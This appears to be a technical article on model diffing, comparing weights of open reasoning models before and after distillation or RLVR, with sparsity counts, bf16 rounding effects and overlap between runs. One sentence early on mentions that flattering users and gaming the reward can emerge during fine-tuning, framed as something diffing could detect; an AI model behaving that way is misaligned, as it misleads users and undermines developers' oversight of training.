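# Identifying which weights change under reasoning fine-tuning in open models

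## Checkpoints, reasoning training and weight differences

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these weights, and a copy of them saved at one point in training is called a checkpoint. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, many developers have published reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before answering. For some of these models, the checkpoint from before the reasoning training is also public. Anyone can download both versions and subtract one from the other, number by number, to see which weights the training changed.

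Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, call this sort of comparison model diffing. It appeals to them partly because fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, takes far less computing than the original training and usually has a narrower aim, so the change should be easier to understand than the whole model. Habits such as flattering the user and gaming the reward can also emerge or grow during fine-tuning, and a developer who spotted them in the comparison could hold back the release. With reasoning models, researchers can ask smaller questions of the same type, such as what changed to make a model stop halfway and retrace its steps. Much model diffing compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. Comparing weights requires no text, so it takes little computing,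 but researchers must still work out what the changed weights do.

### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding table supplies a vector (a row of numbers) for each token. This vector, the model's main data stream, passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. At the end, an output head converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

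Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, write it, with some details left out, as

x_attn = W_o [ softmax( (W_q x)(W_k x)ᵀ / √d ) (W_v x) ]

The query matrix W_q and the key matrix W_k turn each token's vector x into a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. Dividing these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps them moderate, and the softmax function then converts them into shares that add up to one. The value matrix W_v computes a value vector for each token, and each token receives the sum of the value vectors of the tokens it can see, weighted by those shares. A layer runs several of these lookups, called attention heads, in parallel.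 The output projection W_o, labelled o_proj in the model files, maps their combined results back into the main data stream.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately:

x_mlp = W_down [ σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

The gate and up matrices each map the vector to a longer one. The function σ transforms the gate result nonlinearly, and ⊙ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, so the gate lets some entries through and suppresses others. The down matrix then returns the result to the original length. Small normalisation layers, with one weight per entry of the vector, keep the data at a steady scale.

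These parts hold very unequal numbers of weights. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Shao and Wu report about 1.5 billion weights in the embeddings and output head together, 1.7 billion in the output projections, and 2.4 billion in the query, key and value matrices. That leaves about 27 billion of the model's 32.8 billion weights, nearly all in the feed-forward layers' gate, up and down matrices. The percentage of weights that change across a whole model therefore mostly reflects changes in its feed-forward matrices.

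Outsiders can see none of this in a closed model, because it runs on a company's own servers and they can only send it questions. With open weights, a researcher can read every matrix, replace one with the matching matrix from another model, or freeze most of the weights and retrain the rest. For example, DeepSeek's download page for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with about 1.5 billion weights, provides the files under the permissive MIT licence. The training data behind open weights often stays private, though. Most open-weight files also use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose rounding hides very small changes.

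### Two routes to a reasoning model

Reasoning distillation trains a model on the written solutions of a better one. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1*. They collected about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, sampled from an intermediate version of R1 and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 or so, which they classed as unrelated to reasoning, covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, along with some software engineering such as program repair. They then fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the full set for two or three passes, so the distilled models' weights reflect both kinds of examples.

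The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own solutions instead of being shown them, and an automatic check decides whether the final answer is right, by comparing it with the known result for a maths problem or running a set of test cases for a program. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, R1's sister model, with RLVR alone, starting from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its working between the proper tags, and gave that reward the same weight as correctness, so even this minimal training taught a layout as well as problem-solving.

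Most of the open RLVR models in weight comparisons were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case. If four are correct, those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.43). The resulting score, called the advantage, is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. The training program then calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the probability of those tokens, and adjusts the weights to make tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less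 likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single round can gain by shifting any one token's probability. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the reward-based update. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer. The original algorithm also includes a penalty, the KL term, for drift from a reference copy of the model, but recent recipes often drop it, including those in *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

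Distillation trains the model on text from outside, which may be quite unlike anything the model would have written, while RLVR trains it on its own output. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights, also differs. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on example answers, they started the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and lowered it to 5 × 10⁻⁶. For reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, they used 3 × 10⁻⁶. As these differences would suggest, the two methods change the weights differently.

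### What the subtraction yields

The checkpoint that a fine-tuning stage starts from is the parent model. It may be a pretrained base model or one that has already been through some fine-tuning. The weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the parent's weights, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_parent

The subtraction needs two models of the same architecture, so that every entry has a counterpart. Shao and Wu explicitly assume that this difference, ΔW, contains the essential information about where a model's reasoning ability comes from. This is hard to dispute, since two models with the same architecture can differ only in their weights. But ΔW also contains every other change made by the training, and the subtraction doesn't separate those changes from the ones responsible for reasoning.

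Researchers measure how many entries of ΔW differ from zero, how large the change is overall, and in which directions it points. A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show all of this:

```
    parent           fine-tuned            ΔW

 0.50  −0.20        0.53  −0.16        0.03   0.04
 0.10   0.80        0.10   0.80        0      0
```

Two of the four entries changed, so the update sparsity, which is the share of entries that did not change, is 50%. A common way to measure the size of ΔW is to square its entries, add them and take the square root, which gives √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The parent matrix has a size of about 0.97 by the same formula, so the change is roughly 5% of the parent's size.

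The direction of the change shows in what ΔW adds to the output for different inputs. For the input (0.6, 0.8), it adds (0.05, 0). For the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6), it adds (0, 0), because 0.03 × 0.8 and 0.04 × 0.6 cancel. Training has changed the matrix's response to one pattern of input and left its response to the perpendicular pattern unchanged, so ΔW has rank one.

If the 0.04 moves to the bottom right corner, the two new values sit on the diagonal. The count is still two and the size is still 0.05, but every input now gets a different response from before, and the rank is two. If all four entries change by 0.025 instead, the size is still 0.05, but the rank is back to one because the output of this ΔW depends only on the sum of the two inputs. So neither few changed entries nor few directions implies the other. In real matrices, which have thousands of rows, researchers use singular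 value decomposition to list the directions, each with a strength called its singular value.

### The choice of parent

Three public models illustrate the problem of attribution. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is Alibaba's small base model for mathematics. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on their 800,000 examples to produce DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Luo, Tan and colleagues then trained that model with RLVR for 3,800 A100 GPU hours to produce DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. According to its model card, they used GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

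Three subtractions between these checkpoints can show what reasoning training does to the weights. Subtracting the Qwen base from the distilled model gives the effect of distillation, and subtracting the distilled model from DeepScaleR gives the effect of RLVR. Subtracting the Qwen base from DeepScaleR gives the sum of the two effects. This last subtraction is the tempting one because it compares a model with little long-form reasoning to the best reasoner of the family.

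It is also close to useless for studying RLVR. The blogger hav4ik decomposed the weight changes from each step and found singular values of up to 5 for distillation, against about 0.12 for RLVR. Because the largest value is about forty times greater for distillation, the sum of the two changes looks almost entirely like distillation. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the same two steps, 2.8% of weights were unchanged after distillation and 53.8% after RLVR.

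The small example shows how a larger training step can hide a smaller one. Suppose its parent matrix came from an earlier distillation step that started from a base with rows (0.20, 0.10) and (−0.30, 0.40). Distillation changed all four entries, and its ΔW has a size of 0.707. The final matrix also differs from the base in all four entries, by a total size of 0.705. The later step moved only two entries, and only in one direction, so it leaves the count of changed entries at four and reduces the size of the difference by 0.002.

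The distilled model could already solve more than a quarter of the AIME problems before Luo and colleagues trained it. So even with the right checkpoint subtracted, DeepScaleR's ΔW shows how RLVR improved a model that could already reason, and is only weak evidence of how a model learns to reason. R1-Zero minus DeepSeek-V3-Base is more direct evidence of that.

Imprecise model names can also lead to subtracting the wrong parent. Zhu and colleagues list the parent of the distilled model as "Qwen-1.5B", but Alibaba has published both a general Qwen2.5-1.5B and a mathematical version, and DeepSeek used the mathematical one. Subtracting the general model would include Alibaba's mathematical training in ΔW. The six distilled models also have different kinds of parent. The largest began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, while the others began as base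 models. For R1, Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* describes DeepSeek V3 as the base. Guo and colleagues distinguish DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model, from DeepSeek-V3, its instruction-tuned version, and trace R1 to V3-Base. Subtracting V3 from R1 therefore compares two models that both descend from V3-Base, and the difference includes the changes from V3's chat training with their sign reversed.

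### Models without a clean pair

R1 is the model most people would like to analyze, but DeepSeek released none of its intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can measure only the total weight change from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo and colleagues trained R1 in four stages. They first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand conversational worked solutions, producing a checkpoint called Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then produced Dev2, and supervised fine-tuning on the set of 800,000 examples produced Dev3. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1. It lasted 1,700 steps, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness added for the final 400.

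According to the appendix, the fine-tuning that produced Dev3 started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from Dev2. The first round of reinforcement learning therefore influenced R1 only through text, namely solutions sampled from the checkpoint at the end of that round. If R1's weight difference looks more like the result of imitation than of reinforcement, this would be much of the reason.

For other models, the developer never released the base model. Raschka notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, exists only in a variant that lets the user set the level of reasoning effort. Shao and Wu exclude models without a released base from their study.

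Gpt-oss also belongs with the hybrid models, in which one checkpoint both reasons at length and answers directly. Alibaba first released Qwen3 in this form, with a switch in the prompt, and DeepSeek V3.1 is also a hybrid. Both modes use the same weights, so there is no weight difference between them to measure. Subtracting V3.1-Base from V3.1 does give a difference, but it mixes the effects of chat training and reasoning training. The next DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp, has a new attention mechanism, and the weights of its added component have no counterpart in the parent model. Alibaba later published separate instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3 because, as Raschka reports, these were easier to develop and each performed better at its own task.

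### Controls

Since ΔW includes every change made during a training run, researchers need other models to compare it with, such as an instruction-tuned sibling. DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base as R1, and R1's non-reasoning examples reuse parts of V3's fine-tuning data, so changes that appear in both models probably relate to conversation rather than long reasoning. However, V3 scores 39.2% on AIME 2024, while R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of its training, which suggests that V3's ordinary post-training also taught it some mathematics. Subtracting the changes the siblings share could therefore remove some of the reasoning-related changes researchers want to find.

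A second training run from the same parent model helps distinguish consistent weight changes from accidental ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one model twice, varying only the random seed. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. Each run changed about 37% of the weights, so chance alone would give an overlap of 36.7%. But about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other, even though the runs should be equivalent, so a claim about any particular weight needs to hold across seeds.

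The second run can also use different problems. Agentica trained *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* from the same distilled parent as DeepScaleR with a similar recipe, but on about 24,000 programming problems. A change found in both models is unlikely to be specific to mathematics. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models from this parent.

None of these controls separates the effect of reasoning training from that of reinforcement learning in general. That requires a model trained with reinforcement learning for some other purpose. Mukherjee and colleagues include several models trained on preferences, meaning pairs or ratings of better and worse answers. They count these methods as reinforcement learning, which stretches the term, since some of them use a fixed set of answers and the model generates none of its own during training. Preference training left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu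 3 8B, an open chat model, while reinforcement learning on maths problems left 68.5% unchanged in DeepSeekMath 7B. The chat model's higher figure suggests that a high share of unchanged weights is not a mark of reasoning.

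## Counting changed weights in released models

Update sparsity is the easiest thing to calculate from a weight difference. For a parent model with weights θ⁰ and a fine-tuned model with weights θ¹, Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where n is the number of weights and ‖ ‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The word "sparsity" describes only the update. The fine-tuned model itself still has nonzero values almost everywhere.

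Two teams subtracted the same public files but used different rules for what counts as a change, and they reported different shares of unchanged weights. For DeepScaleR and its parent, Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of weights were unchanged, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report 77.4%. For DeepCoder, the figures are 45.5% and 70.3%.

### Two counting rules

Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, or 10⁻⁵. They took this tolerance from PyTorch, a widely used program library for training neural networks, where it is a default setting for checking gradients. Wu and colleagues use the same tolerance. Zhu and colleagues scale theirs to the weight instead. They call a weight w unchanged if its new value ŵ satisfies

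|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |ŵ|)

The bf16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between one storable value and the next grows with the size of the number. Two different stored values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, which is above Zhu's 0.1% threshold. For bf16 files, the relative test therefore counts a weight as changed whenever the two stored numbers differ at all.

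The fixed tolerance treats large and small weights differently:

| Size of the weight | Smallest change bf16 can store | Storage steps the fixed tolerance ignores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | none |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | up to 20 |

Under the fixed rule, a weight of 0.0001 can grow by 9% and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The weight moves more than a hundred storage steps, but the difference is only a tenth of the tolerance.

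For weights above about 0.002 in magnitude, the gap between adjacent bf16 values is larger than 10⁻⁵, so the two rules agree. The fixed tolerance can therefore only overstate the share of unchanged weights in bf16 files. Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite error, using the values 1024.001 and 1024.002. Both values round to 1024 in bf16, so the error can arise only if someone compares them before rounding.

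Small weights may not explain the whole gap for DeepScaleR. They could do so only if at least 23.6% of the model's weights were smaller than about 0.002 and moved by less than the tolerance. The file format could also contribute, since the relative test matches an exact comparison only when both files are in bf16. The fixed-tolerance figure seems reproducible. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) converted both checkpoints to bf16 before subtracting them and found 77.9% of weights unchanged at the same tolerance.

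### Results of three surveys

Mukherjee and colleagues report that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 6% to 15% after SFT. The SFT range comes from three models, two from the Tulu 3 family and one from the Eurus-2 family. Their appendix repeats the reinforcement learning counts with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is close to an exact comparison:

| Fine-tuned model | Training method | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁵) | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁸) |
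|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B RL | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus-7B-KTO | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-SimPO | SimPO | 86.5% | 79.5% |
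| Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO | SimPO | 76.4% | 71.0% |

DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are preference methods, while GRPO, PPO and PRIME train a model on its own answers.

The stricter tolerance lowers every figure, but by very different amounts. Eurus-7B-KTO falls from 96.0% to 71.8%, while the figure for DeepSeekMath hardly changes. The tolerance can also change how models rank by sparsity. The Math-Shepherd model looks sparser than DeepSeekMath at 10⁻⁵ but denser at 10⁻⁸.

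The table is also inconsistent with the headline range. Mistral-ORPO-alpha, which appears only in the appendix, is well below the stated minimum of 68.5%. The main text gives 86.5% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO, but the appendix lists that figure for the other Llama SimPO model.

Zhu and colleagues counted newer models, nearly all of them trained for reasoning, with the relative test. These are their dense models, meaning those without separate experts:

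| Parent | Fine-tuned model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B (as labelled) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed data | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | RLVR, code | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RLVR, code | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | RLVR, mixed data | 38.4% |
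| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | RLVR, mixed data | 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | RLVR, maths | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RLVR, maths | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RLVR, maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, maths | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhu's own model | RLVR, maths | 79.7% |
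| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RLVR, maths | 68.3% |

They summarise the RLVR range as 36% to 92%, but the top figure belongs to a mixture-of-experts model. The dense models stop at 79.9%.

The two Qwen3-14B models make the cleanest comparison in the list. They share a parent model, were both trained on maths, and perform about equally well at it, yet 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after RLVR and only 18.8% after SFT. The RLVR model's sparser update therefore doesn't mean it learned less maths.

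The two ProRL models have the lowest RLVR figures. Their training ran for more than 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Longer and more varied training may change more weights, though the list can't separate the effects of length and variety.

Wu and colleagues add further pairs, counted with the fixed tolerance:

| Parent | Fine-tuned model | Training | Unchanged |
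|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | lul-SFT | SFT, maths | 12.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MiniMath | SFT, maths | 60.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RLVR, code | 70.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLinf-math-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 70.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | E1-Math-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 75.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Aryabhata-1.0 | SFT, maths | 3.2% |
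| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Satori-SFT-7B | SFT, maths | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | RLVR, maths | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | RLVR, maths | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | RLVR, maths | 85.7% |

The counts for SFT and RLVR overlap. MiniMath, an SFT model, has more unchanged weights than the GPG model, which used RLVR. A short run or a low learning rate could produce a figure like MiniMath's. Yu and colleagues found that JustRL, another RLVR model descended from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept only 34.7% of its weights unchanged at the fixed tolerance. SFT of the same parent on fixed sets of answers left 26.6% and 29.0% unchanged. RLVR usually changes far fewer weights than SFT, but an outsider can't reliably tell from the count alone which of the two a developer used.

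### Where the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of changed weights in each layer and matrix of a DPO model and the PRIME model. Nearly every matrix had a similar share, so the changes were spread across the model rather than confined to a few layers. The normalisation layers were the exception, with almost no changes. Rounding may be part of the reason, because these weights are often around 1, where the smallest change that bf16 can store is nearly 0.01.

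Wu and colleagues found much the same in their 7B models. Under RLVR, the share of changed weights was fairly steady across layers, with few changes in the embedding table and output head. SFT also changed the output head considerably, which makes sense because it trains the model to reproduce particular tokens.

Within a matrix, however, the changes are unevenly distributed. Zhu and colleagues examined the 13th layer of the five RLVR models descended from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and mapped how many of the five had changed each weight. The maps show stripes that run along rows in the query, key and value matrices and down columns in the output projection.

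A row of the query matrix computes one entry of the query vector, and a column of the output projection multiplies one entry of the attention heads' combined results. The stripes therefore suggest that RLVR changes the weights for some coordinates of the attention heads much more than for others. In a separate run from the same parent, Zhu and colleagues compared the checkpoints at steps 240, 720 and 1,200. The number of changes grew, but the most heavily changed rows of the query matrix stayed the same, so the pattern forms early. They also found stripes in RLVR versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

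### Agreement between runs

Zhu and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much the sets of changed weights overlap across the five models. For two models, the index is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. The average over all pairs was 0.58 for the query matrix of the 13th layer, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The output projection exceeded chance by the most, at 0.55 compared with 0.37.

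The chance level is high because so many weights changed in these models. Two random sets that each covered about 60% of the matrix would give an index of 0.43. With sets of that size, an index of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights that changed in one model also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance, so the agreement is real but modest. Zhu and colleagues describe the five models' training data as disjoint, but they list the same data mixture for the two ProRL models, which may raise the average somewhat.

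Mukherjee and colleagues used a one-sided measure instead, the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other run. It gives two figures for each pair, because the runs may change different numbers of weights:

| What differed between runs A and B | Share of A's changes found in B (chance) | Share of B's changes found in A (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
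| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

In the second row, A trained on Tulu's preference data and B on answers to maths problems, both with DPO. In the third, A used DPO and B used PRIME, and both started from the same Eurus-2 parent. The overlap is well above chance in every row, so the parent model has some influence on which weights change, regardless of the training data.

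The counting rule affects these comparisons too. At the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found that 18.5% of weights changed in both DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, 15.4% in only one of them and 66.1% in neither. This gives a Jaccard index of 0.54, compared with about 0.15 expected by chance. The margin over chance is much wider than in Zhu's results for a single layer, partly because a whole-model count includes the embeddings and normalisation layers, which change little in either model.

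Fine-tuning can change the same weights differently in two models. About a tenth of the weights that changed in both DeepScaleR and DeepCoder moved in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with RLinf-math, which was also trained on maths from the same parent, and found that the weight differences were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, so the changes in one model are of very little use for predicting the changes in the other.

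### Preference training, agents and distillation

The result for the chat model Tulu 3 8B already suggested that sparse updates are not specific to reasoning fine-tuning. Tulu 3 70B, which was also trained on preference data, has an even sparser update, with 95.2% of its weights unchanged at the fixed tolerance.

Results are more mixed for agents, which are models trained to act over many steps by using tools or searching. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared three agents that others had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. At the fixed tolerance, training had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool-using agent's and 54.3% of the long-document agent's. Among agents built on a small Llama model, it had changed 17.0% of the weights in the one trained on maths and 56.8% in the tool-using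 one. Wu and colleagues object that some of these updates are dense enough to resemble SFT.

The overlap between the agents' changes is also uneven. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were to weights that neither of the other two had changed, compared with about 25% expected by chance. But Yuan and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 27% of the model's weights changed in both the tool-using and long-document agents, which share a parent. That is barely more than the 25% expected by chance, given how many weights changed in each.

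*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same parent model and used the same data. Both versions learned to predict what would happen after an action in simulated household tasks and customer-service conversations. SFT changed more weights under Zhu's relative test, across layers and types of matrix, so the gap between the methods also appears outside maths and programming. The one other difference between the versions is that only the reinforcement-learning version wrote out its reasoning before each prediction.

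The contrast extends beyond language tasks. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), a study of models that control robots, links sparse updates to any training that limits how much the model can change, including a conservative form of SFT.

Even distillation can leave most weights unchanged. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. Yu and colleagues examined seven such models and found 64% to 83% of weights unchanged at the fixed tolerance. The R1 distillation, in which the student copied finished solutions, left about 3% unchanged.

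Mukherjee and colleagues also found exceptions to the usual link between training method and sparsity. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) accordingly groups reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation and with SFT on text close to the model's own. A low count of changed weights is a sign of this kind of training rather than of reasoning.

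### Size, importance and function

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how far they moved. Yu and colleagues found that the R1 distillation changed 97% of the weights in the 1.5B model, and that the size of the change was 11.9% of the parent's size. When they fine-tuned the resulting model on a fixed set of answers, 73% of the weights changed, but the size of the change was only 0.83%. The distillation changed about a third more weights than the fine-tuning did, but the size of its change was about fourteen times as large.

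The number of changed weights also does not measure how much a model learned. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the distilled parent scored 57.2% in Wu's tests. Fine-tuning changed 88% of the weights in lul-SFT, which scored 60.1%, and 40% of the weights in MiniMath, which scored 76.6%. Wu and colleagues also followed two models through reinforcement learning and found that the number of changed weights kept growing while accuracy went up and down.

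The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter even more. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), reinforcement learning changed about 10% of the weights in Qwen3-8B with the usual optimiser, AdamW, and 0.01% with the simpler SGD. This thousandfold gap is unlikely to reflect an equal difference in how much the two models learned.

A weight counted as unchanged may still have moved during training, because the count compares only the start and the end. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 8% of the weights in the PRIME model had received updates that cancelled out. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that training software also often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can build up without appearing in the bf16 version.

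Testing whether the changed weights matter requires experiments that retrain only those weights. Even a successful experiment wouldn't show that no other set would have worked, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, the set of weights that supports learning need not be unique. The count also doesn't show what the changes do. At the fixed tolerance, Tulu 3 8B and the Math-Shepherd model have almost the same sparsity, 81.4% and 80.8%, though Tulu 3 8B was trained on preferences to be a better chat model and the Math-Shepherd model was trained to solve maths problems.

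## Why so many weights look unchanged

RLVR usually makes very small updates to the weights, and bf16 rounding hides many of these updates, so a weight can change during training and still look unchanged in the released file. Researchers disagree about what else keeps the number of changed weights low, and about why separate runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights.

### How bf16 rounds a weight

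A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the seven fraction bits divide that range into 2⁷ = 128 equal parts. Neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and eight times as far apart between 8 and 16.

A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) and 2⁻⁵ (0.03125), where adjacent bf16 values are 0.015625 / 128, or about 0.000122, apart. The closest bf16 value is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. Any result within half a gap (0.000061) of 0.0200195 rounds back to it.

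How far a weight moves in one step depends on the optimiser, which for most of these models is Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, which is the direction and strength of training's push on that weight. It divides this average by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies by the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the division gives 1 and the weight moves by the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky prove in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that with PyTorch's default settings, a step can never exceed ten times the learning rate. With the settings that many large developers use, the limit is about 1.4 times.

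At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is therefore 0.000003. A weight that starts at 0.0200195 needs 21 such steps in one direction to pass the halfway point to the next stored value. At ten times the learning rate, one step would still cover only half the distance to that point.

The 21 steps add up only if the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, known as a master copy. This has 23 fraction bits, so near 0.02 its neighbouring values are only about 0.000000002 apart and every step registers. The software rounds the master copy to bf16 each time the model has to process text. Other programs keep the weights only in bf16, so each step starts from the stored value and rounds straight back to it:

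| Steps taken upwards | 32-bit master copy | bf16 version of the master copy | Weight kept only in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 1 | 0.0200225 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 20 | 0.0200795 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 21 | 0.0200825 | 0.0201416 | 0.0200195 |
| 62 | 0.0202055 | 0.0202637 | 0.0200195 |

The weight in the last column never changes, however long training lasts. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bf16 needs larger learning rates to make up for updates lost to rounding.

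Small weights change much more easily than large ones because their stored values lie closer together. For a weight of 0.0001, one step of 0.000003 crosses six of the gaps between stored values. Miahi and Belilovsky place the threshold between weights that change easily and those that don't at roughly 256 times the learning rate, which is 0.00077 in this example. In the five models they measured, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were above this threshold.

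### Changes in a single step

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using GRPO on competition maths problems. After each of 400 steps, they rounded the weights to bf16 and compared them bit by bit with the previous step's. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values were identical to the previous step's, and that share stayed above 98% at every step.

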